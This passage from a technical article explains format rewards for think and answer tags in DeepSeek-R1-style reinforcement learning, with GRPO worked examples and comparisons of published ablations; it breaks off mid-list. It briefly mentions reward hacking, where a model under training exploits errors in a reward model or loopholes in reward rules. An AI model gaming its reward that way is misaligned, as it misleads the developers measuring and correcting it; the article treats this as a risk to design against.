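# Format rewards for thinking and answer tags in R1-style reasoning training

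## What a format reward is and why DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one

A format reward is a bonus that a language model receives in training for laying out its output in a required way, regardless of the content. Developers use it mostly when they train models to reason. The model is usually required to write its working between "think" tags (the thinking section), then its result between "answer" tags (the answer section). A separate accuracy reward depends on whether the result is correct.

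The Chinese company DeepSeek made this arrangement widely known in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1. Not everyone has followed it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The conventional next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses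 and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token.

Reinforcement learning needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known numerical result, but it doesn't need example responses for the model to copy. For each question, the model samples a complete output, called a rollout, and a program assigns it a number, the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded rollouts more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so, and the loop repeats with new questions.

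This training loop gives the model no example solutions. It can only strengthen what the model already produces some of the time, so the base model matters a good deal. In the supplement to the paper's Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model saw a large amount of mathematical and programming text in pretraining. DeepSeek thinks this is why the model could generate plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

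The optimiser also needs some standard for what counts as a good reward. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the reward to expect. Shao and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples several rollouts for the same question, a group, and scores each against the others. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

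$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size of the number sets how hard the update pushes.

Suppose the question is 12 × 13, the group has four rollouts, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One rollout gets it right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives:

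| Rollout | Final answer | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 146 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 166 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | −0.58 |

If two of the four answers had been right, the mean and the standard deviation would both have been 0.5, and the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when it is rare in its group. If all four had been wrong, or all four right, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. A format bonus changes this calculation because two wrong answers can then earn different rewards.

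The advantages feed into the quantity that GRPO maximises. In the form that DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero, it is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. For a rollout with a positive advantage, raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping removes any gain from raising it further before new rollouts are sampled. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

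When the reward applies to the whole output, as it does here, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout. A bonus for four correctly placed tags therefore raises the score of the entire rollout, including any reasoning between the tags, good or bad.

### The R1-Zero recipe

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. It applied reinforcement learning directly, without first fine-tuning the model on worked examples, a procedure now commonly called zero RL. The optimiser was GRPO. DeepSeek also ran the procedure on a smaller base model, Qwen-32B, and reports that each training step in that run used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 in total, each up to 32,768 tokens long.

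A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek had to supply text that a worked solution would naturally follow. Its template briefly describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer. The template names the two pairs of tags and shows them once, in order, with placeholder words inside. It then includes the question and stops where the assistant's reply would begin. At the start of training, these few lines are the model's only information about the layout.

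The accuracy reward is rule-based. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a program gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, DeepSeek runs the code against test cases. Multiple-choice science questions are also scored as right or wrong. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

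The other part of the reward is the format reward, which DeepSeek describes in one sentence of the January 2025 text as making the model put its thinking process between think tags. The template specifies both think tags and answer tags, but the description of the reward mentions only think tags. The supplement lists a "format checker" beside the code executor and the answer matcher in the reward software, but doesn't give its rules. Anyone copying the recipe is therefore left unsure whether an output earned the bonus if it had good think tags but no answer tags, or if its tags were in the wrong order.

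The January text is also silent on how much the bonus was worth. DeepSeek revised the paper for Nature, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team clarified technical details in response to peer review. In the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company writes that it added the two rewards with the same weight:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

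This confirms that the weights are equal, but it doesn't settle the size of the bonus, since DeepSeek gives no number for a passed format check. If a pass earned 1, like a correct mathematics answer, a wrong answer with perfect tags would tie with a correct answer without them, at 1 each. If a pass earned 0.1, the wrong answer would earn only 0.1 and the correct one would still earn 1.

Both rewards are computed by simple programs. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to judge quality, because it found that a model under large-scale reinforcement learning may exploit their errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining a reward model would also have required more computing power and complicated the pipeline. Checking for tags takes little computing power and involves no learned model whose errors could be exploited, though a rule can still have loopholes.

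During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its outputs grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the majority answer among 64 samples. How much the format reward contributed to these changes is a separate question.

### The reasons for paying for tags

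In the January text, DeepSeek explains the template more than the reward. The template specifies only the structure of the output. DeepSeek left out instructions about content, such as telling the model to reflect or use a particular strategy, so that it could observe how the model developed on its own. The revised text adds that DeepSeek rewarded the format because the tags separate the thinking from the rest of the output, which makes the output easier to interpret and helps with later analysis.

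These reasons concern how people and programs read and measure the output. None of them implies that rewarding the tags makes the answers better.

DeepSeek's later work on R1, the successor model, suggests why a marked boundary between reasoning and answer is useful. R1's training added a reward for keeping to one language, calculated as the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, so a program had to know where the reasoning started and stopped. DeepSeek judged the helpfulness of R1's responses on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness on the whole response. For two benchmarks of open-ended writing, it showed the judging model only the summary, because long reasoning might have biased the verdict. A missing or misplaced tag would disrupt the language reward and the summary-only judgments.

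The format reward helps readability only in the narrow sense that the tags show readers where the reasoning is. They don't make the reasoning itself easier to read. R1-Zero had the format reward throughout training, and DeepSeek still lists poor readability and language mixing as the model's main drawbacks.

A fixed place for the final answer also has a practical use, because it helps the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer, pick the right one. Long reasoning often contains several candidates. In an example that DeepSeek published from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, the model works through an equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait" and starts again from the beginning. An extractor that took the first plausible expression in such a text could easily pick the wrong one.

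In DeepSeek's description, though, the box marks the final answer for extraction in mathematics, and it needs no separate reward. A rollout cannot earn the accuracy reward if the extractor finds no answer in the required form, so the accuracy reward already pushes the model towards that form. The need to extract answers is a good argument for some fixed answer layout, but a weaker one for rewarding think tags separately, unless the extractor relies on those tags to tell the answer from the working.

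The format reward helps the model reason at most by making it follow the template more consistently. The template already puts the thinking section before the answer. This order matters because the model writes from left to right, so the answer can depend on the working only if the working comes first. The format reward does not measure the quality of that working, and a careful derivation earns the same amount as a paragraph of filler.

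The format reward depends only on tags, so it does not reward the increase in reflection that made R1-Zero famous. DeepSeek counted words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many late in training as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. The accuracy reward is the more plausible cause, since rechecking a step sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. This is an inference, because DeepSeek did not run the two rewards separately.

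### What DeepSeek tested

DeepSeek reports no R1-Zero run without the format reward, with a different weight on it, or with a stricter or looser check. The 71.0% on AIME came from using the template, the accuracy reward and the format reward together on one very large base model. This result shows that the combination can work, but not what the format reward contributed or whether the template would have been enough without it.

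Two of DeepSeek's experiments tested other parts of its method but did not vary the format reward. One compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model and found that PPO came close to matching GRPO only after careful tuning. The other trained Qwen-32B for more than 10,000 steps and reached 47.0% on AIME, so the approach is not limited to DeepSeek's own base model.

The closest thing to a test of a reward for presentation is DeepSeek's ablation (a comparison run with one component removed) of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. It is the only reward ablation listed in the supplement's table of contents. Without the reward, the model's outputs drifted steadily towards mixed languages, whereas with it they stayed consistent. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores fell slightly with the reward on. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people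 prefer readable output. The result shows that a reward for presentation can slightly reduce performance, but it should not be applied to the format reward, because a word count over all the reasoning is a much more intrusive demand than a pair of tags.

### How DeepSeek-R1 differed

Before starting reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the model it meant people to use, DeepSeek taught the layout by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of long worked examples. It calls this stage the cold start. DeepSeek added it to avoid the unstable early phase of reinforcement learning from a base model and to make responses pleasant to read.

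Many of the examples came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had human annotators rewrite some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples the same way, and people checked the results. R1-Zero's answer sections usually held only the answer, so DeepSeek also generated a written solution to follow the reasoning. The resulting examples put the reasoning between two special markers, followed by a summary. In the training examples that DeepSeek prints, think tags surround the reasoning, and the solution follows without answer tags.

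Fine-tuning teaches a layout much more directly than a reward does, because every example the model learns to reproduce has the tags in the right place. In reinforcement learning from a base model, the bonus can favour rollouts with the tags only once the model happens to produce them in some rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, accordingly credits the cold start with teaching R1 the think-tag layout.

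A format reward has little effect after that. If every rollout in a group has the right tags, each earns the same bonus, the group average rises by the same amount, and the advantages are the same as they would be without it. The reward makes a difference only when a rollout breaks the layout. DeepSeek does not publish how often R1's rollouts did so, but it was probably rare after thousands of uniform examples.

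Accounts differ on whether R1's first stage of reinforcement learning had a format reward. The January text of *DeepSeek-R1* says this stage used the same training process as R1-Zero, which implies a format reward, but then describes the final reward as the sum of accuracy and language consistency. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists accuracy, language consistency and format rewards. A second stage followed another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. In this stage, DeepSeek returned to R1-Zero's rule-based rewards for reasoning questions, and the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* confirms that these still included a format reward. DeepSeek had started that round of fine-tuning from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the model had learned the layout from the 800,000 samples before the second stage began. The format reward therefore helped maintain a layout the model already used,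 whereas R1-Zero had to learn it from the template and the reward alone.

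## Deciding whether to reward format at all

DeepSeek-R1 already used the tag layout when reinforcement learning began, while R1-Zero had to learn it during training. Whether a model already knows the layout also explains much of what other developers found when they trained models with and without a format reward. The reward made no visible difference to a model that already used the tags, and it helped most with small base models that needed a complicated layout to do the task at all. A heavy penalty for breaking the layout was harmful.

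Most of these comparisons appear to use one training run per setting, and several developers published only training curves, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

### Models that already produce the layout

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STVG-R1*, trained a model to locate events in videos. The model receives a video with numbered objects and a description, such as a man in blue who walks forward and sits down. It must report the object's number and the start and end of the event. The reward has three parts:

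$$R = r_t + r_s + r_f$$

Here $r_t$ is the overlap between the predicted and true time intervals, from 0 to 1. $r_s$ is 1 if the model names the right object and that object appears in the predicted interval. The format reward, $r_f$, is 1 if the reasoning is in think tags and the prediction is in answer tags. Format therefore accounts for a third of the maximum reward.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts text, images and video, with and without the format reward $r_f$. The two training curves were nearly identical. They suggest that the model handles think and answer tags naturally, so it had little to learn from the reward. This is consistent with GRPO, where giving every rollout in a group the same bonus leaves the advantages unchanged. The comparison doesn't include final test scores, so it can't rule out a small difference in accuracy.

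A model can also follow a format well but get the content wrong. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct on MindCube, a benchmark of questions about objects hidden from view in a few photographs of a scene. In one condition, the model had to write a simple map of the scene, reason about it and then answer. Before further training, the model followed the map format well, but only 7.43% of its maps had all the objects in the right positions relative to one another.

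Reinforcement learning then raised answer accuracy in this condition from 41.33% to 50.86%, while the share of fully correct maps fell to 6.67%. With a more detailed map format, accuracy rose from 40.57% to 52.48%, and the share of correct maps fell from 0.10% to zero. With free-form reasoning and no map, accuracy rose from 40.48% to 49.52%. The final accuracies differ by less than 3 points, which is a small gap on a 1,050-question test where sampling error alone is about 1.5 points per score.

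These runs compare layouts, so they don't measure the effect of a format reward. They do show that its benefit would have been limited here, because the model already wrote valid maps and a bonus for valid maps would have rewarded them whether or not they were right.

### When the accuracy reward already requires the tags

Another option is to leave out the format reward and let the model learn the tags from the accuracy reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source project modelled on R1-Zero, took this approach. It applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, including the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, using about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. Its answer extractor compares the text between the answer tags with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so the model needs the answer tags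 to get the accuracy reward, much as R1-Zero needed the box.

Hu and colleagues were surprised by how easily the models learned the layout. Even before training, the base model was likely to produce a well-formed response, and the share of correctly formatted responses rose quickly early in training. Their template helped by spelling out the answer tags more than once and ending with an opening think tag, so the model starts inside the thinking section and only has to close it.

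Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, trained without a format reward, outperformed DeepSeek's zero-RL run from the same base model on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks, with a tenth of the training steps. A format reward is evidently not necessary for a strong result. It is unclear whether leaving it out helped, because Hu and colleagues also used PPO instead of GRPO, dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model and assembled their own training data. They add that in preliminary experiments complicated reward functions were unnecessary and could leave room for reward hacking. This is a reason for caution about format rewards, although the finding concerns complicated rewards in general.

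A separate format reward is redundant if malformed output already fails the task, but only for the parts of the layout that affect success. Under the rule Hu and colleagues describe, an output with a correct answer section would earn a reward of 1 even if the model never closed its thinking section.

The argument also assumes that the model sometimes gets the answer and the tags right in the same rollout. Let $q$ be the chance that a rollout solves the question and $c$ the chance that it has the required tags, and suppose the two are independent. The chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success is then

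$$P = 1 - (1 - cq)^G$$

Suppose a model solves a question 20% of the time, and a response is rewarded only if it is correct and uses the tags. If the model uses the tags 90% of the time, about 80% of groups of eight responses contain at least one rewarded response. If it uses them only 5% of the time, about 8% do. In the other 92% of groups, every reward is 0, so those groups provide no learning signal for GRPO.

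A separate bonus for the tags would help in the second case. In about 34% of groups, at least one of the eight rollouts would have the tags, and the model could learn from the difference between it and the others. Larger groups also help. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, and with the same 5% compliance, 47% of groups of that size would contain a success.

The accuracy reward can teach the layout efficiently if the model already uses it fairly often. If the model rarely uses it, the accuracy reward still favours the right layout in principle, but the model seldom receives that signal.

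### Layouts the model needs in order to search

Search tasks are a harder test of the argument, because some of the tags also trigger searches. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model reasons between think tags and writes a query between search tags. The results appear between information tags, and the model can then reason and search again before it answers. If it gets the search tags wrong, no search runs, and it has to answer from what it learned in training.

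Malformed output is therefore already a handicap, and on the argument above a format reward should add little. Jin and colleagues compared an accuracy reward of 1 or 0 with a reward that also depends on a strict check. To pass, the output must have all its sections in a permitted order, with no stray text between them. The combined reward is:

| | Layout passes | Layout fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | $1 - \lambda_f$ |
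| Wrong answer | $\lambda_f$ | 0 |

They set $\lambda_f$ to 0.2 for models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters and to 0.4 for those with 7 billion. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with both PPO and GRPO, then tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The scores below are the average percentages of answers that exactly match the reference, first without the format reward and then with it.

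| Model size and algorithm | Base model | Change | Instruction-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3 → 38.9 | +8.6 | 32.5 → 33.4 | +0.9 |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2 → 38.2 | +7.0 | 33.6 → 31.9 | −1.7 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1 → 43.4 | +0.3 | 38.5 → 37.0 | −1.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0 → 42.0 | +7.0 | 39.6 → 37.8 | −1.8 |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9 → 45.9 | −2.0 | 43.3 → 45.6 | +2.3 |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2 → 49.1 | +2.9 | 44.6 → 47.1 | +2.5 |

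Jin and colleagues write that the format reward consistently improves final performance, particularly for base models. The results support the claim about base models better than the claim of consistency. The average rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in four. Base models improved in five of six, with a mean gain of 4.0 points, while instruction-tuned models improved in three of six, with a mean gain of 0.1 points.

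Nine of the twelve differences are smaller than 3 points, and they go in both directions. With one score per setting, they could easily be noise. The experiment also favored the format reward, because Jin and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda_f$ and kept the best for each model size, while the accuracy reward had no equivalent setting to tune. Picking the best of four noisy results tends to inflate the reported score.

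The three gains of 7 points or more are harder to dismiss, and all came from base models with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues explain that base models are poor at following instructions for calling the search engine, and that the format reward makes up for this. They also found that raising $\lambda_f$ made training converge faster, but setting it too high reduced final performance.

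The results on individual benchmarks fit this explanation. With PPO training, the format reward raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's score on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions, from 40.6% to 42.8%. On Bamboogle, where a question usually requires combining several facts, it raised the score from 8.8% to 32.3%. The accuracy reward may have taught the model to make a simple search but not to chain several searches together, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

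Low initial compliance can't be the whole explanation, because the same 7-billion-parameter base model gained 7.0 points from the format reward with GRPO and only 0.3 with PPO. Without the format reward, PPO reached 43.1%, against 35.0% for GRPO. Jin and colleagues sampled only five rollouts per question for GRPO, so groups with no success may have been common. For runs that collapsed within the 600 steps, they report the last checkpoint before the collapse, so some of the gap may also reflect how long each run stayed stable. Either way, a format reward can compensate for a weakness in the training setup that a different optimiser wouldn't have.

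A format reward can do little if the model hardly ever attempts the layout. Jin and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, under the same conditions as the Qwen2.5 base model, whose scores here are those it reached with the format reward. The reasoning model rarely called the search engine early in training. With GRPO its training collapsed and it scored 10.0%, against 42.0% for the base model. With PPO it scored 34.4%, against 43.4%. Jin and colleagues blame its weak instruction-following, so skill at reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt an unfamiliar layout.

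In the same study, Jin and colleagues also tried adding 0.1 to the reward when the model gave a wrong answer in the right format but had retrieved a document containing the correct one. The average score fell in three of four comparisons, including from 38.9% to 34.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model with PPO. Their explanation is that the accuracy reward already favours good queries, because good queries lead to correct answers. This redundancy argument seems to hold for the retrieval reward. The format reward may differ because a model has to issue a valid search before the accuracy reward can teach it anything about the quality of its queries.

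*Search-P1* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the argument directly. It also trains models to search, but they must write an explicit plan first. The total reward combines scores for the reasoning path, the final answer and the format. The paper compares three format-reward settings on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models: a soft check that gives some reward to an imperfect layout, a strict check that gives zero reward for any violation, and no format reward.

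Accuracy rose fastest with the soft check. With the strict check, rewards stayed near zero in the early steps because the models made frequent formatting errors. The path and answer scores would otherwise still have produced some reward, so the strict check seems to have set the whole reward to zero when the output was malformed. If so, this is the condition under which a separate format reward is supposed to be unnecessary, yet the models still learned slowly because so few rollouts received any reward.

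Instruction tuning helps with familiar layouts, but the instruction-tuned models still made frequent mistakes when they had to plan, search and answer in a prescribed structure. A developer therefore can't tell whether a model will follow the format from its type alone, base or instruction-tuned.

Xia and colleagues support this comparison with training curves, which show that the soft check led to faster learning but not how much accuracy it added by the end. Comparing the heights of the reward curves is also unreliable, since the three runs calculate the reward differently. Accuracy is the fairer comparison, and the soft check was also ahead on that measure.

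### Penalties that fall on correct answers

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest report of harm from format rewards in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where they applied zero RL to ten base models on school and competition mathematics. Their standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format reward. They compared it with a version that gives −1 to any response that doesn't follow the required format, such as a boxed final answer.

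With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote much longer responses early in training without becoming more accurate, and eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy later fell and its reasoning got shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that rigid format rules hinder exploration, because many base models can't follow them at first, so many of their correct attempts are penalized.

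The interpretation of this result depends on the size and sign of the penalty. Suppose a group has four rollouts. The first has the correct answer but breaks the layout, the second follows the layout but is wrong, and the other two are wrong and break the layout. The table gives each rollout's reward under four rules, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. Hu and colleagues trained with PPO, so their column only shows the advantages their reward would produce under GRPO.

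| Rollout | Correctness alone | Answer counts only inside tags (Hu and colleagues) | −1 for a broken layout (Zeng and colleagues) | $\lambda_f = 0.2$ (Jin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, layout broken | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (0) | −1 (−0.58) | 0.8 (+1.68) |
| Wrong, layout followed | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) | 0 (+1.73) | 0.2 (−0.15) |
| Wrong, layout broken | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) | −1 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.76) |
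| Wrong, layout broken | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (0) | −1 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.76) |

With a reward for correctness alone, the update makes the correct rollout more probable, but with the penalty it makes that rollout less probable and the boxed wrong answer more probable. With the smaller format reward that Jin and colleagues used, the correct rollout still scores far higher than the wrong ones, and the wrong answer in the right layout scores slightly higher than the other wrong answers.

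This plausibly explains what happened to Llama-3.1-8B. If most of its early responses lacked the box, much of the training would have gone into teaching it to include one. The explanation fits Qwen-2.5-7B less well, because that model already boxed its answers. When every rollout has the box, the penalty never applies and the two rewards are the same. One possibility is that long responses sometimes hit the length limit before reaching the box. Such a response earns 0 under the standard reward, like any other failure, but −1 under the penalty, which is less than a wrong answer that finishes. That would push the model towards shorter reasoning, which Zeng and colleagues observed, though they didn't test this explanation.

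Their evidence consists of accuracy and length curves for two models, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere. It also concerns a box around the answer rather than think tags, and a penalty rather than a bonus. It is good evidence against punishing a correct answer more severely than a wrong one because of its layout, but it doesn't show that a small bonus would have done the same damage.

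The standard reward worked on every model Zeng and colleagues tried. Llama-3.1-8B's average over several mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 40.3% to 55.2%. They gave Llama and some of the other weaker models a simpler prompt, because complex prompts often made those models' training unstable. For a task that needs only a checkable answer, asking for less formatting can work better than rewarding more of it.

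### Fine-tuning as an alternative

If a model almost never produces the layout it needs, a developer can train it on worked examples before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1. The evidence on whether this helps the later reinforcement learning is mixed, mainly because the examples teach much more than the tags.

Wang and colleagues found a large benefit from fine-tuning the model on their own examples before reinforcement learning. Their free-form reasoning model scored 59.14% with this step and 49.52% when reinforcement learning started from the original instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning alone reached 55.43%, so the examples clearly taught the model something about the task as well as its format.

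Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short mathematics solutions before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model but ended with lower accuracy, and 500 steps of fine-tuning limited it more than 100 steps did. It also developed less of the checking and backtracking that the base model learned. Zeng and colleagues suggest that imitating short solutions reduced the model's ability to explore.

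Neither experiment isolates the effect of learning the layout. A developer who fine-tunes only to teach the tags should still choose the reasoning in the examples carefully, because the model will learn from it too. DeepSeek's examples for R1 contained long reasoning, which may avoid the problem Zeng and colleagues found with short solutions.

### What to find out before adding the reward

A developer should first measure how often the model follows the format before training. They can sample a few hundred training questions, generate a full group of rollouts for each with the template and sampling settings that training will use, and run the format check on all of them. This pass rate matters more than whether the model is base or instruction-tuned. If nearly every rollout passes, the bonus will cancel out within groups, as it probably did in *STVG-R1*, and there is little reason to add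 it.

If the rate is intermediate, it helps to also measure the share of groups with at least one rollout that is both correct and well formed. If most groups have one, the model can probably learn the layout from the accuracy reward alone. If many groups have correct answers in the wrong layout, or wrong answers in the right layout, but few have a rollout with both right, a modest format bonus can help. If almost no rollout has the layout, the bonus will seldom apply, and a simpler layout, a better template or some fine-tuning is more promising. None of these studies provides a cut-off, so the developer has to judge from the counts.

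Reading the failed outputs also helps, since an output cut off at the length limit lacks its closing tags for a reason unrelated to format. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of truncated responses stayed below 5% for most of their models but was high for Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had fallen into incoherent text in mixed languages. A format reward would count all of these truncated responses as layout errors without addressing their cause.

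Before adding a format reward, a developer can check whether malformed output already scores zero by removing one tag at a time from a correct output and running each version through the reward program. The result may depend on the tag. With an extractor like the one Hu and colleagues describe, removing the answer tags would reduce the reward to zero, but removing the closing think tag might not change it. In that case, the accuracy reward enforces only the answer section, and a developer who also needs a complete thinking section has to enforce it another way.

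Giving malformed output a score of zero is enough only when the model complies reasonably often. In *Search-P1*, models learned more slowly under a strict check, where every violation earned nothing, than with partial credit. For a layout with several steps, the developer should therefore consider compliance and the scoring rule together.

A format reward may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy, provided that something downstream depends on the tags and compliance would otherwise be too low. The search engine in the study by Jin and colleagues can't run without the tags. DeepSeek needed to separate the reasoning from the summary for its language reward and for some of its judgments of R1's responses. A product that hides the reasoning from users also has to separate it from the rest of the response.

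If nothing uses the tags, the simplest choice is to stop requiring them and reward any correct answer the extractor can reliably find, as Zeng and colleagues recommend. If only the final answer has to be machine-readable, the developer can require answer tags or a box and leave the thinking section unmarked.

When these checks leave the decision open, two short training runs that differ only in the format reward can settle it better than any published result. Each run should be repeated with at least one other random seed. This test would probably detect a gain of 7 points on a small base model, but probably not a gain of 1 point. A developer who can't distinguish a gain from noise has little reason to add another reward to maintain.

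## Choosing the tags and the prompt template

Before using a format reward, a developer must choose a layout and write a prompt instructing the model to use it. These choices can matter more than the reward, because a template poorly matched to the model can greatly reduce its accuracy before training begins.

### Which parts to mark

Think tags are enough if no program has to extract a short answer from the response. *RLVER* (2025), for example, trains models to write emotionally supportive replies, and everything after the closing think tag is the reply.

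Answer tags help when the answer could take many forms. In *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), a model reassembles a shuffled image and answers with a grid of integers, which the extractor reads between the answer tags. *RLPR* (2025), which extends this kind of training to general subjects, uses R1-Zero's template so that a program can extract both the thoughts and the answer.

For mathematics, a boxed answer is usually enough, and some models box their answers without being told to. In Open-R1, Hugging Face's public reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, the maintainer lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, reports that Qwen2.5-7B boxed its answers fairly consistently, although the prompt never mentioned a box. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) prompts only for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, with no tags and no format reward. *Adaptive Rollout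 Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) forbids the box and prompts for a last line beginning "Answer:". Either format works as long as the extractor is written for the one the prompt specifies.

A model's existing habits can also interfere with the format. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Logic-RL* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept writing blocks of Python code, which often broke their layout. Removing the system prompt and penalising some of the markup didn't fully fix the problem, and they chose a different model. Line breaks can cause problems too. Open-R1's template put each tag on its own line, and its format check required those line breaks. The model failed to learn this layout until lewtun added a softer check.

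### Ordinary text or reserved tokens

A tag can be ordinary text, which the model generates as several tokens, or a single reserved token, called a control token, that typed text never produces. Mistral's Magistral reasoning models used plain-text think tags in version 2506 and switched to control tokens in versions 2507 and 2509. According to the model card for *Magistral Small 2509*, control tokens make the reasoning easier to parse and keep the model from confusing a tag with the same characters typed in a prompt.

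For zero RL, tags written as ordinary text are easier to use than special tokens. A base model has seen many angle-bracket tags in web pages and code, so it can copy a pair from the template. A newly added token has no learned meaning, and the model will rarely produce it without fine-tuning first. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) applies similar logic to whole templates, using Qwen's chat markers for models that support them but the plain-text R1 template for Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining didn't include such markers. Many decoders drop reserved tokens by default when converting output to text, so anyone using them should make sure the software keeps them.

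### Asking for the layout or teaching it

R1-Zero got its layout from the prompt, and R1 learned it from examples. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also uses examples, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote with a planning phase inside think tags. A prompt is much easier to change than a set of examples, but weaker models may struggle with a long one. *EchoRL* (2026) gives most of its models detailed instructions for a thought section and a solution section, but uses a simplified prompt for Llama-3.1-8B to keep its output stable.

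The template can also supply the opening think tag, which is called prefilling. Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt does this, and Xie and colleagues recommend it because it makes the layout much easier for a base model to follow. However, prefilling also caused a confusing failure in Open-R1.

### The missing opening tag in Open-R1

Open-R1's developers noticed that Qwen and Llama models learned to satisfy the format check almost immediately, while the models DeepSeek had distilled from R1 never seemed to. In the thread *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, lewtun and others traced the problem to the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single string the model reads.

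1. DeepSeek's template ends the prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an opening think tag.
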